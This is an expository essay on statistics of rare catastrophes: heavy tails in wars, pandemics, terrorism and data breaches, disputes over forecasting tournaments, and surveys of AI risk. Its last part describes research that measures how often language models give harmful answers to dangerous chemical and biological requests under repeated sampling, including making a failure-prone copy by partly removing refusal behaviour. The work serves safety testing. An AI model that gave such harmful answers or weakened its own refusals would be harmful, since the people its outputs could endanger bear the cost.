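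Clauset and Woodard (2012), in *Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events*, asked whether the attacks of 11 September 2001 were statistically improbable. They removed the New York attack, which killed 2,749 people by their count, leaving a record in which the largest attack had killed about 500. They then drew 10,000 random resamples of the remaining attacks, fitted a tail to each and calculated the chance that at least one attack in the period would kill 2,749 or more people. With a Pareto tail above ten deaths, the average chance was 30% (90% interval 20–41%). When they also re-estimated the threshold in every resample, the average was 35% and the interval widened to 18–67%. An attack of that size was therefore not very improbable, even when estimated only from much smaller ones.

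This result complicates the claim that only extremes are informative, because most of the data behind the estimate come from attacks with around ten deaths, far fewer than on 11 September. In their *Rejoinder* (2014) to critics of that paper, Clauset and Woodard argue that attack sizes follow a regular pattern, which may allow accurate estimates for large events from the frequency of much less severe ones. Both claims can hold if the tail begins at a low death toll. Even a threshold of ten deaths excludes most attacks, since only about 8% of deadly attacks in the last ten years of the data killed ten or more people.

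Data breaches have the heaviest tail of the four. *The Extreme Risk of Personal Data Breaches & The Erosion of Privacy* (Wheatley, Maillart and Sornette, 2015) estimated from 619 breaches of more than 50,000 records each that α fell from 0.57 in 2007 to 0.37 in 2015. *Data breaches in the catastrophe framework & beyond* (Wheatley, Hofmann and Sornette, 2019) used later data on US breaches and found a similar fall for hacking, from 0.6–0.7 before 2007 to 0.3–0.4 after 2015. Its median forecast for the second half of 2018 was about 0.5 billion stolen records, with a 5% chance of more than 7 billion. The total was close to the median, but one such result is weak evidence about whether the 5% was right.

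### A finite mean from a physical maximum

When ξ is above 1, the fitted distribution has an infinite mean, but the mean death toll must be finite because a toll cannot exceed the world's population. Cirillo and Taleb rescale the tolls so that this limit moves to infinity, fit the tail on that scale, and convert the result back. Cutting the distribution off at the world's population would break the theory's assumptions, since a heavy tail has no upper limit.

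Let L be the threshold, H the world's population and Y the number of deaths. The stretched value is

Z = L − H · log((H − Y)/(H − L))

For events much smaller than H, this changes almost nothing. With a population of 7.7 billion, 10 million deaths become 10.01 million, and the 137.5 million deaths of the Black Death become 138.7 million. Near the limit the stretching is extreme: 7.6 billion deaths become about 33 billion, and Z grows without bound as Y approaches H. The analyst fits a generalized Pareto distribution to Z and reverses the formula. The mean of Y is then finite:

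E[Y] = L + (H − L) · e^(αk) · (αk)^α · Γ(1 − α, αk), with α = 1/ξ and k = σ/H

Γ is the upper incomplete gamma function, which standard software can calculate. Cirillo and Taleb call the result the shadow mean because it includes disasters that are possible but missing from the record.

With past tolls scaled up to today's population, the shadow mean for wars with more than 145,000 deaths is 36.9 million deaths, compared with a recorded average of 17.7 million. Raising the cap H from 7.2 to 9 billion increases the shadow mean only slightly, to 40.4 million.

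For pandemics above 200,000 deaths, Cirillo and Taleb report a shadow mean of 20.1 million, compared with a recorded average of 13.9 million. Their shadow mean appears too low, because the formula gives about 57 million with their published ξ and their scale of 1.17 million for excesses over the threshold. It gives 20.1 million only with a smaller scale, which they derive for pandemics of all sizes. Their figure therefore looks like the mean for all pandemics on the list, for which the recorded average is 4.9 million. If so, that recorded average is too low by a factor of about four, and their overall estimate of 7 million is also too low.

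A cap helps only if the analyst knows it independently of the losses, as with the size of the world's population. Wheatley, Maillart and Sornette instead estimated the maximum size of a data breach from past breaches. Their estimate was about 200 million records, which they expected to grow by half, to about 300 million, within five years. The largest breach in the 2019 paper involved 3 billion records, ten times the projected maximum.

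### When a lognormal fits as well

Corral (2020), in *Scientific comment on "Tail risk of contagious diseases"*, found that a lognormal distribution, which has a finite mean, fitted the same 72 pandemics well. It fitted no better than a Pareto tail for the 21 pandemics above 350,000 deaths, but significantly better when Corral included smaller ones. The estimated α also rose with the threshold, as it would if the data were lognormal. Corral then simulated 72 lognormal pandemics and drew the same kinds of plots that Cirillo and Taleb had used as evidence of an infinite mean. The simulated and real plots looked alike.

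Knowing how epidemics spread is not enough to determine how heavy the tail of their death tolls is. Taleb points out in *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* that an epidemic's growth rate can be thin-tailed while its death toll is heavy-tailed, because the growth rate appears in an exponent. Suppose deaths equal e^r, where r is total growth. If r exceeds s with probability e^(−λs), deaths exceed x with probability x^(−λ), a Pareto tail. If r follows a normal distribution instead, deaths are lognormal. Growth is multiplicative in both cases, and the tails differ only because very high growth occurs more often in one than in the other.

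For pandemics, though, the choice of curve affects the practical conclusion less than one might expect from Corral's objection. Corral's fitted lognormal has a mean of about 25 million deaths, five times the recorded average of 4.9 million. More than half of that mean comes from pandemics that would kill more people than exist, so the lognormal needs a cap as well. Capping deaths at the world's population reduces its mean to about 14 million. The capped Pareto fit has a mean of about 20 million for pandemics of all sizes. The two capped means are closer to each other than either is to the recorded average.

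The choice of curve makes more difference for terrorism. Clauset and Woodard estimate the chance of an attack on the scale of 11 September at 30% with a Pareto tail, 19% with a stretched exponential and 11% with a lognormal. The tails of the last two eventually fall faster than a Pareto. The data do not significantly favour any of the three curves. Clauset and Woodard report all three estimates because averaging would hide the disagreement. In the hacking data, a lognormal and a Pareto tail with an upper limit fit equally well.

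Defenders of extreme value theory can argue that an approximate curve is enough. For a lognormal, the fitted ξ approaches zero as the threshold rises, but so slowly that it is still positive at any realistic threshold. Belzile and Davison consider such approximations acceptable if they extrapolate well to the levels that matter for the application. This argument is reasonable for a loss two or three times the largest on record, but much weaker for one a thousand times the largest, where a Pareto and a lognormal that fit all the data equally well can give very different probabilities.

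### Clusters and changing hazards

The simplest versions of both theorems assume independent losses, but one software flaw can expose dozens of firms in the same week. Analysts traditionally keep only the largest loss in each cluster, which reduces the sample. If the 30 large losses in the insurance example came from only six separate causes, and losses with the same cause were always of similar size, the Hill standard error would be closer to 0.33 (0.8/√6) than to 0.15.

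The analyst must also decide what counts as one event. Cirillo and Taleb treat the Second World War as a single conflict because its battles were clearly connected. But historians also group more than a century of campaigns as the Mongol invasions, which creates a very large event that may not have been a single conflict. When Cirillo and Taleb resampled the data and varied the death tolls, the estimate of ξ hardly changed. They also found that the largest wars of the past five centuries occurred at random times, with no visible trend. This supports treating the wars as independent, although there are too few very large ones to detect a weak dependence.

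A hazard that changes over time is harder to forecast, but sometimes only the number of events changes. Deadly terrorist attacks rose from 180 in 1999 to 3,555 in 2006, mostly because of the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan, but the fraction that killed at least ten people stayed about the same. Clauset and Woodard could therefore keep the fitted tail and vary only the number of attacks. For 2012–2021, they forecast a 4–12% chance of another attack on the scale of 11 September if there were 400 deadly attacks a year, 19–46% if there were 2,000, and 64–94% if there were 10,000. Each range reflects the three tail curves, so the uncertain number of future attacks affected the forecast more than the disputed shape of the tail.

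In *Predicting hazards of climate extremes*, Pacifici, Padoan and Mysiak (2025) analyse 4,055 records of losses and deaths from floods, storms and extreme temperatures in the European Union between 1980 and 2023. The largest 5% of losses account for 64% of the total. Extreme losses have become a smaller share of all recorded losses, but their number per year has stayed fairly steady. Pacifici and colleagues attribute the falling share partly to better reporting and partly to a real increase in small and medium losses. Their model lets the frequency of extremes vary from year to year but keeps the shape parameter ξ fixed, so that all 44 years of data help to estimate it.

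Both papers by Wheatley and colleagues found that the tail for data breaches has become heavier, which would make a fixed ξ wrong. However, they cite a 2016 study by Edwards and others that found no such change, so the question is not settled. Wheatley and colleagues estimated α from a moving window of 50 hacking incidents, which gives a standard error of about 14% of the estimate even if the tail is exactly Pareto. A longer window would be more precise but would include breaches from a time when companies stored far less data.

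Even researchers who use the theory doubt that old records describe present hazards. Taleb and colleagues warn that growing global travel makes the historical intervals between pandemics a poor guide to current risk. Cirillo and Taleb make a similar point about war, since a conflict in ancient Italy could not have reached Australia but a modern one could spread across the world. In both cases they expect the records to understate the danger, which strengthens the argument for precaution, but how much to correct for this is still a matter of judgement.

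## Asking forecasters for probabilities

When past losses are few or out of date, forecasters can still use judgement to estimate a probability. Tournament organisers test that judgement by asking many people the same questions and scoring their answers once the outcomes are known.

IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence services, sponsored the best-known forecasting tournament from 2011 to 2015. A team led by the psychologists Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers won it by finding the most accurate forecasters (the "superforecasters"), training others and combining their answers. *False Dichotomy Alert* (Tetlock, Lu and Mellers, 2022) reports that on more than 400 questions over four years, the team's average Brier scores were 25–70% lower than those of its rivals. The rivals included an official control group, competing research teams and a prediction market in which intelligence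 analysts could draw on classified information.

The organisers chose questions about events that experts gave a 10–90% chance, such as the collapse of the Assad regime in 2013. They avoided questions that nearly everyone would get right, such as whether a nuclear war would kill more than 100 million people the next day. The results are therefore strong evidence about moderately likely events, but almost none about very unlikely ones. Tetlock and colleagues accept this and see sound statistical reasons to expect that the gains from their methods will "fall toward zero for increasingly rare events", but add that nobody knows how rare an event has to be before the gains disappear.

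### Precaution and tacit probabilities

Tetlock and colleagues argue for trying anyway, mainly because no government can prepare for every disaster someone can imagine. It has to set priorities, and these depend on how likely each disaster seems, even if nobody states a number. If there were no way to reject weak claims, anyone with a worst-case story could block genetically modified crops or the Large Hadron Collider. Taleb and colleagues, whose paper they were answering, concede that some risk claims are frivolous and limit strict precaution to heavy-tailed harms that multiply and threaten whole systems, as epidemics do. Tetlock and colleagues reply that this leaves open how implausible a story must be before people can ignore it.

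Better forecasters would also raise fewer false alarms. In an illustration loosely based on tournament data, if both groups catch half of the real threats, regular forecasters raise the alarm in 31% of the cases where there is no threat, and superforecasters in 16%. Policymakers would still have to decide how many false alarms to accept. Tetlock and colleagues ask what a prudent US president would have done if intelligence briefings in the autumn of 2019 had raised the chance of a pandemic in 2020 from 1% to 10%.

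Some advice on AI policy tries to rely less on probability estimates. *How can policymakers manage AI risks under uncertainty?* (Régis, Tiedrich and Bérubé, 2026) describes a guide that recommends reducing vulnerabilities, limiting the spread of harm and keeping the capacity to adapt, because governments cannot reliably estimate the probability, timing or severity of many AI risks. These measures help against many kinds of failure, so they depend less on any single forecast. But a government with a limited budget must still choose which vulnerabilities to reduce first, and the argument about tacit probabilities applies to that choice too.

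### Expected harm above a level

Taleb (2019), in *On the Statistical Differences between Binary Forecasts and Real World Payoffs*, objects that even a perfect probability leaves out most of what matters about a heavy-tailed harm. He describes a trader who predicted that the market would rise while holding a position that would profit if it fell. A rise was more likely, but a fall could be very large, so the position had a positive expected return. In 2007 the bank Morgan Stanley tried to protect itself against a "collapse" in property prices. Its position would gain from a mild decline but lose heavily from a severe one, so correctly predicting that prices would fall was not enough to protect it.

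The expected harm above a level K has two parts. Every loss beyond K contributes at least K, which gives K·P(X > K). Losses also go beyond K by varying amounts, and the average of that excess (counting smaller losses as zero) is the sum of the chances of passing each further dollar. Together,

G(K) = K·P(X > K) + ∫_K^∞ P(X > x) dx

For a Pareto tail, P(X > x) = P(X > K)·(K/x)^α. If α is above 1, the integral is K·P(X > K)/(α − 1), and the total becomes

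G(K) = K·P(X > K)·α/(α − 1)

Suppose a forecaster correctly gives a 1% chance that an accident will cost more than $1 billion. Multiplying the two numbers gives $10 million, but the expected harm above $1 billion depends on the tail:

| α | Multiplier α/(α − 1) | Expected harm above $1 billion |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.5 | $15 million |
| 2 | 2 | $20 million |
| 1.5 | 3 | $30 million |
| 1.1 | 11 | $110 million |
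| 1 or less | Infinite | Infinite |

All five hazards would produce the same record of yes-or-no outcomes, so a forecaster who gave each a 1% probability would get the same Brier score on all of them. For thin-tailed quantities the multiplier is close to 1, so people can treat the probability and the expected harm as nearly interchangeable.

The probability of a large loss and the expected harm from such losses can move in opposite directions. Taleb shows this with a lognormal distribution whose mean stays fixed while its spread grows. If the mean loss is $1 billion and σ, the standard deviation of the logarithm, rises from 0.5 to 2, the chance of a loss above $1 billion falls from 40% to 16%. The expected harm from losses above that level rises from about $600 million to $840 million, because such losses become rarer but much larger. A forecaster who correctly lowered the probability would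 seem to be reporting an improvement, even though the expected harm from large losses had risen.

### A small error in the probability

Taleb, Richman and colleagues (2023), in *The Probability Conflation*, add a further result, about converting probabilities into loss levels. If P is the chance of exceeding K in a Pareto tail with scale L, then

K = L·P^(−1/α)

Suppose an insurer wants a reserve that covers all but the worst 1% of years. A forecaster says that the chance of losses above $1 billion is 1%, so the insurer sets aside $1 billion. If the true chance is higher, the reserve should have been larger:

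| True chance of exceeding $1 billion | Reserve needed, α = 3 | α = 1.1 | α = 0.62 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | $1.3 billion | $1.9 billion | $3.1 billion |
| 5% | $1.7 billion | $4.3 billion | $13 billion |

The last column uses the exponent that Cirillo and Taleb estimated for pandemics. A forecaster who says 1% when the true probability is 5% worsens their expected Brier score by only 0.0016, but with that exponent, a reserve based on the forecast is too small by a factor of 13.

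Taleb and colleagues also treat the probability as uncertain, giving it a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1. A beta distribution with parameters 1 and 99, for example, has a mean of 1% and a standard deviation of about one percentage point. With α = 1.1 and L = 1, a probability of exactly 1% corresponds to a loss level of 66. Averaged over the uncertain probability, the loss level is about 685, and for α of 1 or less the average is infinite.

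The average is infinite because this beta distribution allows probabilities arbitrarily close to zero, which correspond to enormous losses. With α = 1.1, ruling out probabilities below 0.1% would keep every matching level below about 534. The result also matters more to someone choosing a reserve or the height of a levee than to someone using a tournament forecast. A tournament question fixes the level in advance, so an error in the probability changes the expected harm only in proportion. A forecast of 1% when the true probability is 5% makes the estimated harm above $1 billion five times too small, for any α above 1.

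### What the two sides disagree about

Part of the quarrel is about what tournaments are for. Taleb and colleagues called superforecasting a "masquerade" that assesses tails with sports-like contests when it should use extreme value theory. Tetlock and colleagues answer that they designed the tournaments to improve short-range forecasts. For a war that might kill millions, they would ask forecasters for whole distributions and use a different score, such as the logarithmic score. Taleb and colleagues accept that forecasters can estimate the chance of exceeding a level even when the mean is infinite, but they consider such estimates useless for managing risk.

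They disagree more deeply about whether a better probability leads to better decisions. *The Probability Conflation* maintains that being good at predicting P(X > K) "provides no information" on the expected harm, which is a stronger claim than the formula supports. If α stays the same, expected harm rises in proportion to the probability, so the pandemic warning in Tetlock's example would raise expected harm tenfold. In Clauset and Woodard's forecasts of terrorism, the number of future attacks mattered more than the choice of tail curve, and next year's number of attacks is a good question for a tournament. Taleb's claim holds when the tail changes along with the probability, as in the lognormal example.

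Taleb and colleagues also ask whether refining the chance of a conflict in the South China Sea from 15% to 17% would change any practical decision. If α is fixed, that change raises the expected harm by 13%. Lowering α from 1.1 to 1.05 nearly doubles the expected harm, because the multiplier goes from 11 to 21. Their doubt seems justified here, since nobody knows α for wars that precisely.

When α is 1 or less, the expected harm is infinite at any probability above zero, so a more accurate probability does not improve the forecast of expected harm. Pasquale Cirillo (*Forecasting*, 2020) calls such quantities "trivially not predictable" and recommends treating anything with α up to 2.5 as unpredictable in practice. Estimates of α for pandemics, wars, terrorism and data breaches are all below 2.5. But this rule concerns averages. If deaths are capped at the world's population, the expected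 number is finite and depends on the probability.

Tetlock and colleagues say that, as of 2022, nobody had tested whether training can improve forecasts of rare events. Testing this would require far more questions than tournaments usually ask, because few of the events would happen.

### Asking at several levels

Asking for probabilities at two or more levels goes some way towards meeting Taleb's objection, because the answers contain information about the tail. If the chance of exceeding K₁ is P₁ and the chance of exceeding a higher level K₂ is P₂, a Pareto tail through both points has

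α = log(P₁/P₂) / log(K₂/K₁)

If the forecaster who said 1% for $1 billion also says 0.05% for $10 billion, α is about 1.3 and the expected harm above $1 billion is about $43 million. If the second answer is 0.08%, α is about 1.1 and the expected harm is about $113 million. At 0.1%, the expected harm is infinite. The calculation now includes severity, but the result depends on differences of a few hundredths of a percentage point, in a range where forecasters have little experience and almost no feedback.

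One can also bound the expected harm without choosing a curve. Suppose the forecaster gives a 1% chance of a loss above $1 billion, 0.05% above $10 billion and 0.0025% above $100 billion. The chance of exceeding a level can only fall as the level rises, so if each loss counts for at most $100 billion, the expected harm from losses above $1 billion must be between $17 million and $145 million. More levels would narrow the range. However, losses can still exceed the highest level, and Taleb notes that replicating an open-ended loss with yes-or-no bets would take an infinite series of them.

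A whole distribution solves this problem only if the forecaster has a reason for the shape of its tail. Taleb and colleagues also want the full distribution, but they would derive its tail from extreme value theory. They argue that an estimated exponent, unlike a list of exceedance probabilities, can be used to extrapolate beyond the data. Estimating the exponent requires past losses, so for a new hazard the forecaster has to choose the exponent or the maximum loss by judgement as well.

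Forecasts about biological weapons show why asking about one level of severity is not enough. In the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, superforecasters and subject experts gave forecasts for several levels. According to *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?*, the biology experts expected more attacks with at least 1,000 deaths than the superforecasters did, but fewer with at least 100,000. On engineered pathogens, the median expert gave a 3% chance of a catastrophe and a 1% chance of human extinction, while the median superforecaster gave 0.8% and 0.01%. The groups differ by a factor of about four on catastrophe and a hundred on extinction, so much of their disagreement is about whether a catastrophe would lead to extinction.

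### Forecasts of harm from AI

The Forecasting Research Institute, which organised that tournament, also runs a regular survey of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives the results for May and June 2026. In September the institute began publishing forecasts by AI models. Each figure is the median of four leading models' answers, and the institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) describes the forecasts. For biology, *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* collected forecasts from 46 experts and 22 generalist forecasters.

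| Harm | Period | Forecasters | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-driven event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage | By 2050 | AI experts | 62% |
| | | Superforecasters | 70% |
| | | General public | 35% |
| AI-caused catastrophe killing at least 10% of people | By 2030 | AI experts | 0.3% |
| | | AI models | 0.47% |
| | By 2050 | AI experts | 2% |
| | | AI models | 6% |
| Human-caused epidemic with 100,000 deaths | Per year | Biology experts | 0.3% |
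| The same, if AI reaches certain abilities in biology | Per year | Biology experts | 1.5% |

The AI models differ among themselves by a factor of five on the chance of catastrophe by 2050, from 1.5% to 7.5%.

The experts' probabilities for 2050 fall by a factor of 31, from 62% for the smaller event to 2% for the catastrophe, while the minimum death toll rises about 16-million-fold. A Pareto tail through both points would have an α of about 0.2, making it heavier than the estimated tail for data breaches. This comparison is rough because financial damage alone can satisfy the question about the smaller event. Counting only deaths would lower the 62% and make α smaller still. Multiplying each probability by its minimum death toll gives 31 deaths for the smaller event and about 16 million for the catastrophe. Nearly all of the expected deaths therefore depend on the 2%, which is far outside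 the range in which tournaments have shown forecasters to be accurate.

MIT's survey of experts comes closer to asking for a whole distribution. According to MIT FutureTech, each expert divided 100 points among five levels of severity, from negligible to catastrophic, for each of 24 AI risks over 2025–2030. Catastrophic meant, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in damage or the collapse of democratic norms. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophic harm if organisations carried on as usual. The highest chance was 21.5%, for AI systems with dangerous capabilities, according to Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026). The top level has no upper limit, so the 21.5% covers both a loss of $101 billion and the death of most of humanity,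 without a separate probability for each.

These figures are also hard to reconcile with the institute's survey, in which experts gave at most a one-in-four chance of an event with 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2031. The MIT figure for a single risk is almost as high, although its threshold for deaths is 20,000 times higher. This may be partly because MIT included intangible harms and reported mean probabilities, which a few very high answers can raise, while the institute reported medians. The thresholds also equate deaths with money at different rates. If the two halves of each threshold are equally severe, one death is equivalent to $100,000 in damage in MIT's survey, $2 billion in the institute's, and $2.2 million in one of the thresholds for the AI models (100,000 deaths or $220 billion).

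A forecast of expected harm has to include both how likely an event is and how severe it would be. *Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* considers AI that helps more science graduates make pathogens and plan attacks. It estimates that the annual chance of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker might rise from 0.15% to 1.0%, adding 12,000 expected deaths a year. Dividing those deaths by the 0.85-percentage-point rise gives an average of about 1.4 million deaths per epidemic. If each epidemic killed 100,000 people, the same rise would add only 850 expected deaths a year. Six experts and five superforecasters who reviewed the estimate gave similar medians, but with high uncertainty.

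The institute's survey also includes some forecasts of amounts. The FBI recorded nearly $21 billion in losses from cyber-enabled crime in 2025. Assuming rapid AI progress, the experts' median forecast for 2031 is $70 billion, with a one-in-four chance of at least $93 billion. These two numbers describe the middle of the distribution fairly well. A government planning for an extreme year would also need the experts' forecast of the amount that losses have only a 1% chance of exceeding.

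### Questions with known answers

The deadlines for all these forecasts of catastrophe are still years away, so the evidence on accuracy comes from easier questions. Of the 172 questions in the 2022 tournament, 38 had known answers by mid-2025, on subjects such as renewable energy, nuclear weapons and AI benchmarks. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* finds that superforecasters and subject experts were about equally accurate overall. This gives no clear reason to prefer either group's probability of extinction from engineered pathogens, though the two differ by a factor of a hundred.

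The Forecasting Research Institute has also tried to connect a short-term result with a long-term risk, as Tetlock and colleagues recommend. In its study *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters predicted the outcome of a randomised trial of whether AI helps people with laboratory work in biology. They also gave the probability of a human-caused outbreak in 2028 with at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage, so that researchers could see whether forecasters who were more accurate about the trial viewed this risk differently. The outbreak forecasts varied widely. Even a clear link would show only what the more accurate forecasters believe, since the trial cannot test the outbreak forecasts.

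The institute reports that an AI model matched superforecasters on its benchmark of ordinary questions in July 2026. Researchers can also easily ask a model for probabilities at many levels of severity, which would fill the gap between 50 deaths and 800 million. But *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander 2026) points out that researchers still need to learn how this success declines on less conventional questions. A model that has learned from ordinary questions lacks feedback about extreme events, just as human forecasters do.

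Forecasters have a clearer record on AI progress, which they have mostly underestimated. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes an experiment from 2021–2023 in which AI experts and superforecasters both guessed too low on benchmarks such as MATH, a set of mathematics problems. The actual results were far out in the tails of their forecast distributions. Machine learning researchers' forecasts had improved by the second year, but superforecasters' forecasts were still too low. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, finds the same pattern in the most recent 18 months it covers, with superforecasters and the general public underestimating progress the most.

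Those errors matter for the forecasts of harm because the experts in the 2026 survey expect faster progress to bring more risk. They put the chance of an AI-caused catastrophe by 2050 at 1% if progress to 2030 is slow and 5% if it is rapid. If they have again underestimated the chance of rapid progress, their overall figure of 2% is too low by their own reasoning.

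## Measuring rare failures before release

Developers can run an AI model millions of times before releasing it, which nobody can do with a pandemic. A language model picks each word partly at random, so it may refuse a harmful request on one try and answer it on the next. If testers can measure how often it answers, they can estimate the rate of rare failures by experiment, without relying on old records or judgement. They can also check some of their estimates within weeks of release.

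### What a clean test rules out

Safety tests usually contain hundreds or thousands of queries, while people send deployed models billions a day, as Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) point out in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*. A test of 1,000 queries can easily miss failures that will happen often at that scale.

| True failure rate | Chance that 1,000 queries show no failure | Expected failures in a billion queries |
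|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 37% | 1 million |
| 1 in 10,000 | 90% | 100,000 |
| 1 in a million | 99.9% | 1,000 |

A test of 1,000 queries that finds no failures is good evidence only that the failure rate is below about 0.3%, because at that rate the test would still find none 5% of the time. At a rate of 0.3%, a billion queries would produce 3 million failures.

Larger tests soon become impractical. In *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) calculate that measuring a failure rate of 1 in 100,000 to within about a tenth of its value takes 10 million runs. For *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) at OpenAI searched about 700,000 real conversations for new kinds of misbehaviour, but they could count on finding only kinds that occur in at least 0.003% of responses, or nearly 30,000 times in a billion.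 Researchers therefore either extrapolate from the riskiest test queries or make failures more frequent in testing and correct the estimate to account for this.

### Extrapolating from the riskiest queries

Jones and colleagues, most of them at the AI company Anthropic, start by measuring each query's elicitation probability, p, which is the chance that a random answer to it shows the unwanted behaviour. A query with a p of 1 in 10,000 and one with a p of 1 in a billion would both almost always pass a one-answer test, but an answer to the first is 100,000 times as likely to show the behaviour.

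They then convert each probability to a score,

ψ = −log(−log p)

With natural logarithms, a p of one in a million scores −2.63, one in 10,000 scores −2.22, and one half scores 0.37. Scores can take any value, so a line drawn through them never implies a probability above 1, however far it is extended.

The next step is to take the ten highest scores in the test and fit a straight line,

log(share of queries scoring above ψ) = b − aψ

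In a deployment of n queries, the riskiest one should be near the level that one query in n exceeds. Setting the share to 1/n gives that level, the counterpart of a return level for losses:

ψₙ = (b + log n)/a, and so pₙ = exp(−exp(−ψₙ))

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, in the case where ξ is zero and the tail of the scores falls exponentially. The theory does not guarantee that ξ is zero for these scores. Jones and colleagues motivate the assumption by analogy with how regularly language models improve with more training, and test whether the forecasts work.

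Suppose that in a test of 1,000 queries, the highest elicitation probability is 1 in 10,000 and the tenth highest is one in a million. A line through just those two points gives:

| Number of queries | Score of the riskiest | Its elicitation probability |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | −2.63 | 0.0001% (measured) |
| 1,000 | −2.22 | 0.01% (measured) |
| 10,000 | −1.81 | 0.2% |
| 100,000 | −1.41 | 1.7% |
| 1 billion | 0.21 | 45% |

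No query in the test was likely to produce a failure on a single try, yet the fitted line implies that a billion queries will include one that produces a failure almost half the time. The forecast is also sensitive to the highest measured probability. If that had been 1 in 100,000, the forecast for 100,000 queries would have fallen from 1.7% to 0.03%. Fitting ten points instead of two reduces this sensitivity but does not remove it.

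To test the method, Jones and colleagues had a model write 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological topics. They mostly measured the probability that a model would output one specific sentence containing the information sought, because they could calculate this from the model's word probabilities without repeated sampling. They then used samples of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the worst-query risk, which is the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 other queries.

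The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true worst-query risk 72% of the time and underestimated it 34% of the time. For comparison, Jones and colleagues fitted a bell curve to all the scores, which amounts to assuming that −log p is lognormal. That method underestimated the risk 72% of the time.

The method's average error was 1.7 powers of ten (a factor of about 50), compared with 2.4 (a factor of about 250) for the lognormal. If 72% of its forecasts were off by less than one power of ten, the rest must have been off by at least 3.5 powers of ten on average. With only 100 test queries and a deployment of 10,000, the method did no better than the lognormal (errors of 2.15 and 2.10), presumably because the top ten of 100 queries are not very extreme. With 1,000 test queries, its error fell to 1.29, while the lognormal's barely changed.

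A deployment can be risky even if no single query is. The chance of at least one failure when each query gets one answer is

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ)

If a million queries each have an independent one-in-a-million chance of causing a failure, the chance of at least one failure is 63%. Forecasts of this combined risk were off by an average of 1.3 orders of magnitude, compared with 2.5 for forecasts based on a lognormal distribution.

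None of these experiments extrapolated by more than a factor of 1,000, whereas going from 1,000 queries to a billion requires a factor of a million. Jones and colleagues expect the line to continue, but their forecasts in a related experiment tended to be too high, and more so the further they extrapolated.

### Sampling from a more failure-prone copy

Measuring the probability of one fixed sentence misses every other way of giving the same harmful answer. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) estimate the probability of any harmful answer, as rated by another AI model. They first showed how much a single try can miss by comparing it with 10,000 tries, using 313 harmful requests and five small models with openly available weights. The single try used the model's most likely word at each step, and the 10,000 tries used random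 sampling.

| Model | Requests with a harmful answer on one try | With at least one in 10,000 tries |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

The judge's mistakes could account for some of this increase. A judge that wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000 would flag at least one answer to 63% of requests even if none were harmful. But the same judge flagged only 17.9% of requests for Olmo, so unless it made many more mistakes on other models' answers, most of the 74% of requests flagged for Llama-3.1-8B did get a harmful answer.

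Trying every request 10,000 times is expensive. Angell and colleagues reduce the cost with importance sampling, which draws samples from a distribution where the rare event is common and reweights them to recover the original probability. They make an altered copy of the model by partly removing the pattern of internal activity associated with refusing requests. They then sample k answers from the copy and calculate

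estimate = (1/k) · Σ h(xᵢ) · p(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ)

where h is 1 if the judge rates answer xᵢ harmful and 0 if not, p(xᵢ) is the probability that the original model gives exactly that answer, and q(xᵢ) is the probability that the copy does.

Suppose the original gives a harmful answer once in 10,000 tries and the copy does so half the time, with the same mix of wordings among their harmful answers. The copy is 5,000 times as likely to give each harmful answer, so each gets a weight of 1/5,000. In 500 samples from the copy, about 250 are harmful, and their weights sum to about 0.05. Dividing by 500 gives about 0.0001, the correct probability. A set of 500 samples from the original would contain no harmful answers 95% of the time.

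In practice, the copy does not keep the same mix of wordings, so some answers get much larger weights than others. To limit this, Angell and colleagues blend the copy's word choices with the original's, or let the original take over after the first few words. Their estimates matched those from brute-force sampling with 10–20 times fewer samples. However, they could check them against only 10,000 samples per request, too few to measure probabilities far below 1 in 10,000 reliably, so they could not verify their estimate of 5 in a trillion for one request.

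### Failures that the copy misses

Importance sampling can go wrong in the same way as a short record of losses. Suppose the original model fails once in 10,000 tries, and its failures are split equally between two kinds. The copy often produces the first kind but produces the second only once in a million tries, so each failure of the second kind has a weight of 50. In 500 samples the copy will almost certainly produce none of the second kind, and the estimate will be about half the true value. In about one in 2,000 such experiments the copy will produce one, and the estimate will jump to around 0.1, a thousand times too high.

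Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, describe this problem and try to control it. They retrain the copy to make the failure more common, limiting the changes to its weights when a few samples start to dominate the estimate. Unlike Angell's method, theirs does not need examples of the failure to start. It was on average more than 800 times as efficient as ordinary sampling for simple events, such as particular words appearing in the output, with probabilities between one in 10 million and one in a billion. With 128 samples per estimate on the older model GPT-2, 95% of estimates for events this rare were within a factor of about 16 of the true probability. The method needs a numerical measure of how close an answer is to failing, which is easier to define for a word than for an agent deleting someone's data.

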